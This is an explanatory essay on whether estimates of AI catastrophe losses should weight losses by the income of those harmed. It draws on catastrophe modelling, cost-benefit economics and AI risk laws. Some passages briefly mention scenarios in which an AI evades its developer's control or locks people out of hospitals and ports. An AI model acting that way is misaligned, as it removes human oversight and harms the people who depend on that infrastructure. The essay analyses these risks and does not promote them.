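# Equity weighting and the distribution of AI catastrophe losses across people and countries

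## How AI risk estimates add up losses

Equity weighting means multiplying losses by factors that depend on who bears them before adding the losses together. Climate economists have argued about it for decades. Some hold that a dollar of flood damage should count for more in a poor country than in a rich one, while others count the dollars equally and leave help for the poor to other policies. The World Bank takes a related approach to natural disasters that considers how well victims can recover. The same choice arises in estimates of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), which cover events such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, engineered pandemics and the loss of human control over an AI system. Analysts of these risks usually produce a single figure in dollars or deaths. This total is unweighted, so a dollar of loss counts the same whoever bears it.

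### The catastrophe model

AI risk estimates add up losses with arithmetic that comes from insurance. A catastrophe model combines possible events, the people and things exposed to them, and the damage each would suffer to simulate a distribution of losses. *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence* (2026) dates the standard form of these models to the 1990s. Real catastrophes are too rare for reliable statistics, so modellers use a few hundred historical records to generate tens of thousands of simulated events.

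*NatPar* (2026), a paper on modelling natural catastrophes, divides the work into four blocks. The hazard block lists events, each with a frequency, a strength and a geographic footprint. The exposure block records the location, value and features (such as building type) of the assets at risk. The vulnerability function converts an event's strength into a damage ratio, which is the share of the exposed value that the event destroys. Vulnerability here means physical susceptibility to damage, so a brick house may be more vulnerable to an earthquake than a steel-framed one, regardless of the owner's savings. The fourth block applies the deductibles and limits that convert the physical loss into what an insurer owes, which excludes uninsured losses.

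A made-up model with three events is enough to show the outputs.

| Event | Chance per year | Value exposed | Damage ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $2 billion | 5% | $100 million |
| B | 2% | $5 billion | 20% | $1 billion |
| C | 0.5% | $10 billion | 60% | $6 billion |

The expected annual loss is the sum of each loss times its chance. Event A contributes $10 million, B $20 million and C $30 million, for a total of $60 million. Half of that total comes from C, an event most people would never live to see. The exceedance curve gives the chance that a year's losses reach or pass a given size. If at most one event strikes in any year, that chance is 12.5% for $100 million, 2.5% for $1 billion and 0.5% for $6 billion. Insurers need both outputs because a firm that can cover an average loss of $60 million a year may not survive a year with a $6 billion loss.

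The table has no column for who owns the exposed property. Event B's row would look the same whether the event destroyed a billion dollars of holiday homes or a billion dollars of smallholdings.

### What AI analysts put in the loss column

AI risk analysts have kept this structure. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems continuously, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of the harm that results from a system's behaviour. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for AI insurance, builds its pricing formula around severity × probability × usage. Exposure in a flood model means the houses on the plain, but in the insurance blueprint it means the amount of AI that the policyholder runs, ideally measured from telemetry such as the volume of calls to a model. That makes sense for pricing a firm's policy, but the people who could be harmed enter the formula only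 through the size of their claims.

The most developed method comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events by the probability that the sequence runs to its end and by the harm if it does. For deliberate misuse, they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year. As an invented example, suppose fifty criminal groups each attempt four attacks a year, one attempt in twenty succeeds, and each success costs the victim $2 million. Ten attacks then succeed in an average year, and the expected annual damage is $20 million.

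The inputs come mostly from expert judgement, since data on harm from AI are scarce. The modellers estimate each quantity for a world with little or no AI, then ask experts how it would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers, and revise them. Each answer is a best guess with a low and a high bound. A computer then draws a value for each quantity from the resulting ranges and multiplies the values together, repeating this thousands of times.

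In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and expressed each result as expected annual economic damage. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time raised the estimate above the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

Harm in this cyber work is economic damage in US dollars. The method would allow other units, and Murray and colleagues let the choice depend on the domain, such as dollars for an attack on a bank or deaths for a pathogen. They do not claim that the method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as disruption of the labour market. An analyst who adds up only the harms that the method can handle therefore leaves out wages lost through such disruption, which has the same effect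 as giving them a weight of zero, regardless of any view about equity.

The other limit concerns rare, enormous losses. The simulations vary the experts' uncertain inputs but do not simulate good and bad years. When SaferAI reports an "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage", the percentage therefore describes uncertainty about the average annual loss, unlike the percentages on an insurer's exceedance curve. In the example above, an expert might be unsure whether the expected annual loss is $40 million or $80 million, but that range would not show the 0.5% chance of losing $6 billion. Murray and colleagues say that the method probably understates the total where losses are fat-tailed, with a few extreme events accounting for much of the harm, and they recommend modelling the tail separately.

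Extreme events are the whole subject of Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*. Their worry is that analysts cannot give a probability to a catastrophe that nobody has imagined. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios, that insurance underwriters attach probabilities and losses to them, and that the two groups repeat the exercise while staying independent of each other. The mathematics starts from a standard insurance formula for total loss up to time t:

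X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the random number of catastrophes that have happened by time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them, a single number that is zero or larger. In the simplest version, the expected total loss is the expected number of catastrophes times the average loss per catastrophe. The formula suits an insurer, who has to pay the total and can ignore how it is divided among the victims.

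Carpenter has since turned the idea into a policy proposal. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) calls for the US government to run an exercise for AI catastrophes similar to the one the Treasury runs each year for terrorism. Under its Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, the Treasury describes an attack in detail and requires most insurers that offer the relevant cover to estimate their losses. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The paper puts the cost of the existing programme at $4 million to $7 million a year, and cites one modelled attack on nuclear plants, with losses above $240 billion, as a sign of the scale it can handle.

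Insurers in that exercise divide the loss into the amount within their own deductibles, their share of the amount above that, and the amount the federal government would have to cover. This breakdown covers only insurance claims, so it leaves out the losses of families without insurance. An AI version built the same way would give the government good figures for insured property but little information about people whose losses are not insured.

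Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has used dollars more ambitiously, as a common scale for all kinds of disaster. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system, 12 of them concrete enough to value in dollars. They define severity as the number of people affected and the degree to which each is affected, but use economic impact as a proxy because, they argue, worse blackouts, pandemics, wars and storms tend to cost more.

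That is plausible for disasters in one place, but it can fail across places with different incomes, as one of Apollo's own calculations shows. In the scenario, a security AI locks people out of hospitals, ports and other infrastructure. The scenario's source leaves the location ambiguous, so Stix and colleagues assume that it all happens in the United States, as they do in such cases for consistency. For an upper bound, they take the damage Hurricane Maria did in Puerto Rico in 2017, which was $90 billion, or 87% of the island's annual output, and apply the same percentage to US output to get $25.4 trillion. The hurricane cost roughly $27,000 per resident in Puerto Rico, while the hypothetical US disaster would cost roughly $75,000 per resident. Some of the gap is inflation. Most of the rest is because Americans produce more on average, so losing the same share of output means losing more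 dollars. Stix and colleagues concede that economic impact may not be the perfect proxy, and they mention measures based on health or well-being as alternatives that would need further research.

### Deaths and dollars on one scale

Apollo values the loss from human extinction at $543.5 trillion. This is the average of $487 trillion, the world's total wealth, and $600 trillion, the legal scholar Richard Posner's 2004 estimate, which used a value of a statistical life of $50,000.

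The value of a statistical life (VSL) is what people pay for small reductions in the risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 for a safety measure that lowers each person's chance of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million, though nobody has put a price on their own life. The VSL depends on what people can afford, so estimates differ greatly between rich and poor countries. Posner's $50,000 is far below the $10 million in this example. At $50,000 per life, $600 trillion implies 12 billion lives, far more than the number alive today.

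Other analysts put deaths and dollar losses on the same severity scale without stating a VSL. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in which 272 experts rated AI risks, the top severity level pairs more than a million deaths with property damage of $100 billion to over $10 trillion. Dividing the lower bound for damage by the lower bound for deaths gives $100,000 per death. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses a six-level scale that starts from numbers of deaths and converts them into equally severe amounts of other harms, with dollar thresholds from $10 million to $400 trillion.

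Lawmakers have written a pairing of this kind into statute. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large AI developers to assess and report on "catastrophic risk". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online copy of the law, that means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

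- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people; or
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, finds that the two laws define catastrophic risk identically. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill with similar thresholds and a stronger consequence. Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, citing the news site Politico, reports that the bill would let the government block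 a model's release if the model poses an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control.

If the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion mark equally grave events, they imply a value of $20 million per casualty. The implied figure for a death would be higher, since serious injuries also count as casualties. The drafters may have had no exchange rate in mind and simply wanted two separate grounds for attention. But anyone who uses the thresholds to compare a deadly event with an expensive one still applies that rate. It is 200 times the $100,000 implied by the experts' severity scale and 400 times Posner's figure. These differences are large enough that an analyst's choice of rate can change whether a pandemic ranks above or below a financial crash.

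The thresholds are also the same wherever the loss falls. A billion dollars is 2,000 houses worth $500,000 each, or 50,000 houses worth $20,000 each, so a disaster in the poorer place has to destroy 25 times as many homes to reach the dollar threshold. The casualty threshold doesn't depend on property values because it counts people. Both thresholds apply to a single incident, so a billion dollars lost in small thefts across a thousand incidents would not meet the definition.

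### What an income weight would change

The usual argument for treating those two sets of houses differently is based on the observation that the same loss harms a poor family more than a rich one. A loss of $1,000 may force a family living on $5,000 a year to skip meals or take a child out of school, while a family living on $500,000 a year pays it out of savings. Economists explain this by saying that each additional dollar of income adds less to a person's well-being than the one before.

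An income weight turns the observation into a number:

weight = (income / reference income)^(−η)

The reference income is the income whose weight is set to one, and η (eta) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. The formula follows from a standard assumption in economics that the value of an extra dollar to someone with income c is proportional to c^(−η). Dividing that value by the value of an extra dollar at the reference income gives the weight. At η = 0, every weight is one and the result is the unweighted total. At η = 1, a person with half another person's income gets twice the weight.

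If the victims of event B in the made-up model earn $10,000 a year and the victims of event C earn the reference income of $40,000, the weight on B's losses at η = 1 is 4. B's share of the expected annual loss rises from $20 million to $80 million, overtaking C's, which stays at $30 million. At η = 2 the weight is 16 and B's share becomes $320 million. The result therefore depends a good deal on η, and economists do not agree on its size. The choice of reference income changes the total but not the ranking. Setting it at $10,000 instead would shrink all the weights in the same proportion, so the total would be much smaller, but B's share would still exceed C's by the same ratio.

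The formula gives every dollar a victim loses the same value as the first, which is accurate only when the loss is small relative to the victim's income. Catastrophes are likely to cause larger losses, in which each further dollar lost matters more to the victim than the one before. At η = 1, someone who loses half their income loses about 39% more well-being than the simple weight implies.

To apply equity weights in a catastrophe model, an analyst using Carpenter's formula would have to split each loss Z into the parts that fall on different income groups, multiply each part by that group's weight, and only then add them up. Current AI estimates mostly discard the information this requires. SaferAI's damage per attack and Apollo's economic impact, like Carpenter's Z, are already totals over all the victims, so an analyst would have to go back and find out who the victims were before weighting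 the losses. Natural-catastrophe models make this somewhat easier, because their exposure block holds locations that a modeller could match to income data.

None of the estimates described here applies an equity weight, and no other AI risk estimate on the preprint server arXiv seems to, though an unpublished government or industry model might. The closest is *AI Harmonics* (2025), which takes the Lorenz curve, a graph economists use to show how unequally income is distributed within a country, and applies it to the severity of AI harms. Its index is 0.85 for political and economic harms, where the affected groups cluster in the most severe classes, and 0.51 for financial and business harms, which are spread more evenly along the scale. The index measures inequality between mild and severe harms and does not weight them by the incomes of the people harmed.

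## The case for unweighted totals with a breakdown of who loses

Many economists would advise AI risk analysts to continue leaving out equity weights. They accept that losing $1,000 hurts a poor family more than a rich one. But they want the total in unweighted dollars, with a separate table of each group's losses, so that elected officials can decide how much those losses should matter.

### The compensation test

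In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed the test behind most cost-benefit analysis. A policy passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the people who gain from it could compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. Suppose a security rule costs AI developers $40 million a year and cuts the losses from cyberattacks by $60 million. The rule passes because the potential victims could pay the developers $50 million and both groups would be better off than without it. The test applies to policies rather than to catastrophe totals, but the $60 million benefit is calculated from those totals.

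The test needs only dollar amounts. In *Introduction to Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Arnold Harberger (2008), one of the best-known critics of weights, reduces the method to three rules: value a benefit at what the recipient would pay for it, value a cost at what the supplier would accept, and add up the results regardless of who gains or loses. He concedes that the third rule is the controversial one. If you asked a hundred people whether an extra dollar does more good for a poor person or a rich one, he says, nearly all would choose the poor person.

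That intuition is hard to turn into a number. Choices between goods show which ones a person prefers, and choices between gambles show how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as that person gets richer. Neither shows whether one person's extra dollar is worth more than somebody else's. As Viscusi (2025) explains in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, if a utility function u(x) explains someone's choices, so does a + b·u(x) for any positive b. Doubling b doubles the apparent value of every dollar to that person without changing any predicted choice. Weighting by income requires assuming that everyone shares the same scale, which data on choices cannot confirm.

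One problem with the Kaldor-Hicks test is that it can approve a change and then, once the change has happened, approve reversing it. This is possible because the change alters prices and incomes, and therefore what people are able to pay. *Cost Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights*, by the legal scholar Matthew Adler, traces this criticism to Tibor Scitovsky in 1941.

### Leaving redistribution to taxes

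Someone can care a great deal about inequality and still think a loss total is the wrong place to deal with it. *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) models a government that can redistribute income through taxes or through its choice of public programmes. People in the model differ in how much they can earn per hour, and they adjust how much they work in response to taxes. The government can see their income but not their earning ability. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that however much the government cares about equality, it should choose the programmes with the largest unweighted benefits and do all its redistributing through taxes. This holds even for a government concerned only with the worst-off.

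The proof replaces one programme with another plus a change in taxes. In a made-up example, programme X would prevent $50 million of losses among poor households and $10 million among rich ones. Programme Y costs the same and would prevent $20 million of losses among the poor and $80 million among the rich. If the rich earn four times as much as the poor, an income weight with η = 1 favours X. But the government could choose Y, raise taxes on the rich by $70 million and cut taxes on the poor by $30 million. Both groups would then be as well off as under X, and the government would have $40 million left over. Nobody would work less than under X, because each level of income would bring the same overall reward.

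In the 1990s the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell extended this reasoning to legal rules. A liability rule that favours the poor discourages work just as an equally redistributive tax would, and it also distorts how careful people are. The tax therefore achieves the same redistribution with less distortion.

Hylland and Zeckhauser list several cases in which their result fails or holds only in part. One that matters a good deal for catastrophes is that people with the same income may get different benefits from a programme. An income tax cannot compensate a family whose savings vanished in a cyberattack without giving the same relief to a neighbour on the same salary who lost nothing. Hylland and Zeckhauser also leave political obstacles out of their formal model, which has a single government that can tax the winners and pay the losers. No such government has authority over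 both an AI developer in one country and its victims in another.

Redistribution through taxes also has a cost, which the economist Nathaniel Hendren (2020) uses to argue for modest weights. High taxes on the rich and transfers to the poor both tend to reduce how much people earn, so the government must give up more than a dollar elsewhere to get a dollar to a poor family. A programme that delivers the dollar directly avoids that extra cost. Hendren therefore estimates that efficiency alone justifies counting benefits to the poor about 1.5 to 2 times as heavily as benefits to the rich.

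### Harberger's wasteful project

Larger weights can favor projects that hardly anyone would defend. Harberger (1978) first raised this objection in the *Journal of Political Economy* and later restated it with a small example, in which the people who benefit from a project are poor, with an average weight of 1.5, and the people who pay for it are rich, with an average weight of 0.5.

| | Unweighted | Weight | Weighted |
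|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 500 | 1.5 | 750 |
| Costs | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Net result | −500 | | +250 |

The project turns 1,000 into 500, yet it is still worth doing once the weights are applied. Sending the beneficiaries 500 in cash would clearly be better if the transfer itself cost nothing. Harberger grants that real transfers are never free and supposes that a third of the money collected is lost to administration and the damage taxes do. The government would then have to collect 750 to deliver 500, wasting 250. The project wastes 500, so the government should still reject it.

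With the same leakage, however, Harberger finds another project just acceptable. Its benefits of 600 have a weight of 1.2 and its costs of 900 have a weight of 0.8, so weighted benefits and costs both equal 720. If the winners' weight is k times the payers' weight, the weighted test allows spending up to k dollars for each dollar of benefit. For victims who earn $10,000 and taxpayers who earn $40,000, an income weight with η = 1 would justify spending $4 to prevent $1 of loss. With η = 2, it would justify spending $16. Harberger thinks most people would refuse to follow weights that far. Keeping weights within a narrow range, such as 0.9 to 1.1, would do little harm but would also redistribute little, and people who favor weights tend not to want such a narrow range.

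Harberger had also complained in 1978 that weights can lead to marginal tax rates that fall as income rises, which the public considers unfair. This can happen because a higher rate on a low bracket discourages work only in that bracket but raises money from everyone above it. Harberger was therefore faulting weights for helping the poor too much in one setting and too little in another. In *On the Use of Distributional Weights in Social Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1980), the economist Richard Layard called the pair of objections "Morton's Fork", after a fifteenth-century tax collector's argument that caught people whether they lived lavishly or frugally.

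Harberger's arithmetic is correct, but it only establishes a ceiling on weights. His example allows a ratio of 1.5, the bottom of Hendren's range, when transfers lose a third of the money. The ceiling also depends on the transfer being a real alternative. If no government will send the money, an expensive precaution may be the only help the victims get, and a ratio of 4 looks less absurd.

Harberger also objects that income weights are too uncertain to include in the calculation. He is willing to put prices on things that markets don't sell, including lives. Without a price per life, a government might spend $10 million per life saved on straightening a road while neglecting stop signs that save lives for $1 million each. But he would include a value only if economists can estimate it to within 10% or 20%, or even 30%. If the plausible range spans several hundred per cent, he would leave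 the matter to the authorities. Income weights fail that test. According to the OECD's *Distribution and cost-benefit analysis*, there is no easy answer to what value they should take, and in the earlier three-event model, raising η from 1 to 2 quadrupled event B's weighted loss.

AI catastrophe estimates would fail the test too, since nobody knows the chance of losing control of an AI system to within 30%. An analyst who publishes such estimates can hardly reject weights for being imprecise. A more convincing objection to weights is that the uncertainties differ in kind. Evidence could narrow estimates of how often cyberattacks succeed, but people disagree about η partly because they disagree about ethics. A reader who sees only a weighted total cannot tell how much of it comes from evidence and how much from the modeller's ethics.

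### What the reviewers of the US guidance advised

In 2023, the White House budget office proposed revising Circular A-4, the government's handbook for analyzing regulations, to let US agencies use income weights, with η = 1.4, in their main analysis. Nine experts reviewed the draft. One of them, Blomquist (2025), later compiled the comments in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*. By Blomquist's reading, eight of the nine wanted the conventional, unweighted result to remain the primary one. The ninth, Christina Romer, did not say this but asked agencies to report costs and benefits by income group before applying any weights. The budget office kept the weights in the final version, but the Trump administration later revoked the revision.

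The eight differed in how much they disliked weights. Kenneth Gillingham strongly supported allowing a weighted analysis alongside the standard one, but objected to making it the primary analysis because the research was still young. Viscusi wanted the section on weights deleted. Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2020) had already argued in *Efficiency without Apology* for keeping weights out of "core" cost-benefit analysis so that it remains a test of efficiency.

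Several of the reviewers' reasons carry over to AI estimates. Joseph Aldy warned that a weighted result could become a black box, since readers cannot tell from a single figure whether a rule would bring the poorest tenth of households more than it costs them. Joseph Cordes stressed that it is hard to find out who finally bears a cost. A bank that loses money to an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, may pass the loss on to shareholders, customers or staff, whose incomes are very different. Blomquist argued that cost-benefit analysis has survived many changes of administration because of its scientific objectivity, and that asking agency economists to build weights into their main result would push them towards supporting the administration's position.

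Scott Farrow pointed out that weights change how analysts treat transfers. If $100 moves from one person to another, the unweighted total stays the same, but a weighted total rises or falls depending on their incomes. A weighted model of AI-assisted theft would therefore need to exclude the thief's gain, because otherwise a poor thief robbing a rich victim would register as an improvement.

Aldy and Viscusi added that agencies already favour the poor implicitly. US agencies generally apply one average value of a statistical life (VSL) to everybody, regardless of income. Viscusi reports that if the VSL rises in proportion to income, the average is 1.9 times the figure for a worker at the 10th percentile of income and 1.4 times the figure for one at the 25th. Adding an income weight would count the same disadvantage twice. This objection is sound for deaths, but it doesn't apply to stolen savings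 or wrecked property, which analysts value at what the victims actually lost. The use of a single VSL also undercuts the idea that conventional analysis is free of weights.

Most of the reviewers who discussed geography wanted the main analysis to cover US citizens and residents, with effects on foreigners reported separately. This is a question of standing, meaning whether a person's losses count at all in an analysis. Blomquist would count foreigners' losses indirectly, to the extent that Americans would pay to prevent them. Apart from that, a US agency that followed this advice when analyzing a worldwide AI catastrophe would give most victims zero weight in its headline figure.

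### A loss table for every simulated event

The reviewers wanted agencies to consider who gains and who loses. Blomquist found general support for estimating the effects on each group when they are likely to matter, regardless of any weights applied later. Cordes compared this to tax policy, where analysts show who pays a tax separately from its effect on the economy and leave the weighing to politicians. Cary Coglianese suggested a plain "statement of the distribution" of a rule's impacts.

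For an AI catastrophe model, this would mean that every simulated event comes with a table of losses by country and income group. A made-up attack on a payment network that serves two countries might produce this one:

| Group | Average income | People affected | Total loss | Loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer country, higher incomes | $80,000 | 200,000 | $400 million | $2,000 |
| Richer country, lower incomes | $40,000 | 300,000 | $300 million | $1,000 |
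| Poorer country, higher incomes | $10,000 | 400,000 | $200 million | $500 |
| Poorer country, lower incomes | $2,500 | 1,000,000 | $100 million | $100 |

The unweighted total is $1 billion, and 30% of it falls on the poorer country. Readers who prefer income weights can calculate the weighted total from the table without rerunning the model. With η = 1 and a reference income of $40,000, the weights are 0.5, 1, 4 and 16, the total is $2.9 billion, and the poorer country's share is 83%. If the modeller had published only the $2.9 billion, readers could not have recovered the unweighted total.

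An insurer needs the unweighted total. If it had covered all these losses in full, it would owe $1 billion, and setting aside the weighted total of $2.9 billion would tie up money it could use elsewhere. Setting aside too little is more dangerous. An attack that hit only the first group would cost the insurer $400 million, but the weighted loss would be $200 million, so an insurer that held only the weighted amount could go bankrupt. The unweighted total is also the right number for a reinsurer, which insures other insurers, and for a treasury working out how much it might have to pay under a government guarantee.

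The table has to list each event separately, because averages over all events would hide which groups suffer together. Ten thousand simulated events, 190 countries and five income groups make 9.5 million entries, which an ordinary computer can store. Estimating them is much harder, since a modeller would have to work out where the victims live, what they earn and whether they could pass the loss on. Blomquist expects estimates for groups to be less precise than estimates of the total, which is one of his reasons for keeping the two separate.

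Models also need to use the same groups. Viscusi found that US agencies pursuing the Biden administration's equity goals had defined disadvantage in many ways, including living in a rural area, being over 65 and living near a highway. He proposes one standard set of income categories for every agency. A global model of AI losses would need categories in dollars rather than national fifths, because someone in the top fifth of a poor country may earn less than someone in the bottom fifth of a rich one. Blomquist adds that a breakdown of benefits without a matching breakdown of costs can mislead. A rule that protects poor households from AI-assisted fraud might still leave them worse off if it raises their banking costs by more than it saves them.

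### Whether anyone would compensate the victims

The taxes-and-transfers argument depends on governments compensating the poor for their losses. *The social cost of carbon and inequality* (Kornek, Klenert and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens to climate policy if they don't. The social cost of carbon is the damage done by one extra unit of emissions, and it guides how high a carbon price should be. In the paper's model, a global planner sets a carbon price for each country, and national governments decide how to share the costs of climate policy and climate damage among households. The planner cannot move money between households, and in the main version no money moves between countries.

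If every government redistributes according to its own country's preferences, and the value of an extra dollar is roughly inversely proportional to income (η ≈ 1), the right carbon price is about what it would be if everyone within each country had the same income. Analysts can then leave inequality within countries out of the climate calculation, much as Hylland and Zeckhauser would predict. But Kornek and colleagues found that if even one country merely refunds each household's carbon tax and leaves poor households to bear unusually large climate damage, the social cost of carbon tends to rise in every country. This happens because emissions anywhere add to the damage those households suffer.

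In one simulation, every household in a region, rich or poor, suffered the same dollar damage and got no compensation. The social cost of carbon in some regions was then four times what it would have been without inequality inside them. When redistribution followed national preferences, the largest increase was about 40%. Nobody seems to have run the same calculation for AI, but the same reasoning should apply wherever a precaution in one country protects households in another. How much a developer in California should spend on preventing misuse would then depend partly on whether governments elsewhere compensate victims in their countries.

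Courts could in principle do what governments fail to do, but Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes the obstacles when AI harm crosses a border. Victims have to establish which country's courts can hear the case and which country's law applies. Standards of compensation differ, and some countries have weak courts and hardly any insurance market. In one of Tran's examples, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a Meta model, and the chatbot gives patients false information. The local company's liability is fairly clear, but Meta's is unsettled. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, but the claim did not go ahead. The European Union proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove their case, but never adopted it.

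International conventions on nuclear accidents and compensation programmes for vaccine injuries can pay victims where private insurance falls short. Tran takes design principles from them, such as shared compensation funds and strict liability, under which victims need not prove fault. But Tran doubts that states competing for an advantage in AI will agree on binding rules, and asks why taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that may not benefit the public as vaccines do.

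Insurance would also have to be large enough. Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of the whole industry, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies list remote dangers in a share prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how likely such an incident is. But insurance has already fallen short on a smaller scale. In the same prospectus, Anthropic disclosed a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. That is only 1.5 times the $1 billion of damage that California's law sets as a threshold for catastrophe, and copyright holders are much easier to identify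 than the victims of a worldwide cyberattack.

Full compensation is therefore unlikely for poor victims of a large cross-border catastrophe. But the taxes-and-transfers argument still largely holds for a loss within one rich country that has working courts and a solvent treasury. No transfer can compensate the dead, and human extinction would leave nobody to make or receive transfers.

### Whether equal weights are neutral

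Defenders of unweighted totals can reply that the Kaldor-Hicks test requires only that the gains be large enough to cover the losses, not that the losers actually be compensated. Some of its supporters expect each person to win from some policies and lose from others, so that most people come out ahead in the long run. That hope is reasonable for many small regulations but poor for a catastrophe, because a family that loses everything in a single event may never get the chance to gain from other policies.

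Their better reply is that a lack of compensation is a reason to set up a compensation scheme. If an attack destroys the savings of a family on $2,500 a year, counting the loss sixteen times over does not bring any of the money back. A fund could, and its designers would need to know the loss in dollars for each country and income group. But weighting can help that family before the attack by directing more protection towards people like them, which may be worth more than a claim on a fund that governments have yet to create.

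Critics also deny that the unweighted total is neutral. Hendren points out that the Kaldor-Hicks test is mathematically the same as a weighted test in which everyone's weight is one. That means setting η at zero, as if an extra dollar were worth as much to a millionaire as to someone who can't afford food. Hardly anyone believes that, as Harberger's imaginary poll of a hundred people suggests, so an analyst who refuses to choose η ends up with one of its least plausible values.

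Some defenders of unweighted totals accept that these set η at zero. Farrow recommended keeping it there in the main analysis, for continuity with earlier practice. Adding up dollar losses, like counting damaged houses, need not involve any judgment about well-being, but using the total to decide whom a government protects does. *Efficiency vs Welfare in Benefit Cost Analysis*, an article in favour of weights in government funding, opens with a wealthy community asking for $40 million to build a levee. The project passes the unweighted test because the houses behind the levee are expensive. A poorer town with as many homes in the same danger could fail the test because its houses are worth less.

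## The case for weighting losses by income

A poor country, like the poorer town, can lose out because its homes are cheap. Yet the families who lose them suffer at least as much as richer families would, and often more, because they lack insurance and government aid. Eser, Matthey and Bünger (2025) give this as their reason for using income weights in *Handbuch Umweltkosten*, the German Environment Agency's guide to pricing pollution. They accept that nobody would need weights if polluters promptly compensated the people they harm, but they do not think that is realistic when the victims live in another part of the world or in another generation.

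### From a utility function to a weight

The income weight comes from a utility function, a formula for how well off someone is at a given level of income c. Climate economists nearly always use this one:

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), or u(c) = ln c when η = 1

The utility function's slope, c^(−η), is the value of one more dollar. A 1% rise in income lowers that value by about η% for rich and poor alike, because η is constant.

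Suppose a victim with income c loses a small amount, L dollars. The victim's well-being falls by about L × c^(−η). If someone at the reference income r loses M dollars, that person's well-being falls by about M × r^(−η). The two losses hurt equally when

M = L × (c / r)^(−η)

The income weight is the factor that multiplies L. A weight of 4 means that losing $1 hurts the victim as much as losing $4 would hurt someone at the reference income. The formula holds only for losses that are small relative to income.

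With the US median as the reference income, the weights are:

| Victim's income | η = 1 | η = 1.4 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half of the US median | 2 | 2.6 | 4 |
| One third | 3 | 4.7 | 9 |
| One eighteenth | 18 | 57 | 324 |

The last row is roughly the gap between sub-Saharan Africa and the United States. *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Anthoff and Emmerling, 2016) puts average output per person in 2014 at $2,841 in sub-Saharan Africa and $51,011 in the United States. Choosing η = 2 instead of η = 1 doubles the weight for someone on half the median income, but multiplies it by 18 for the average person in sub-Saharan Africa. The choice of η can therefore largely determine a worldwide total even when it hardly matters within one country.

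Those output figures are adjusted for the lower prices in poorer countries. Anthoff and Emmerling prefer such figures because people's well-being depends on what they can buy where they live, and market exchange rates make poor countries look poorer than they are. For example, if an income is worth $2,000 at market rates but buys as much as $5,000 would in the United States, using the $2,000 figure makes the weight 3.6 times as high as using the $5,000 figure at η = 1.4.

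### How economists estimate η

Economists cannot observe what a dollar is worth to somebody, so they mostly infer η from choices. One method is to study how much people give up to avoid risk, as when they buy insurance. A worker who faces equal chances of a 50% raise and a 50% pay cut would give up 13% of their income to avoid the gamble if η is 1, and 25% if η is 2. Decisions about saving reveal a similar preference about having money in good years or bad years.

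Income tax schedules offer another clue. The usual method assumes that legislators want every taxpayer to sacrifice the same amount of well-being, which implies

η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

Tax schedules can be used to estimate η, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises, if we assume that legislators set taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of wellbeing. If someone pays 20% of their income in tax and 30% on the last dollar, η is about 1.6. With a flat tax, it would be 1. The assumption is the weak point, because legislators also worry about work incentives and re-election.

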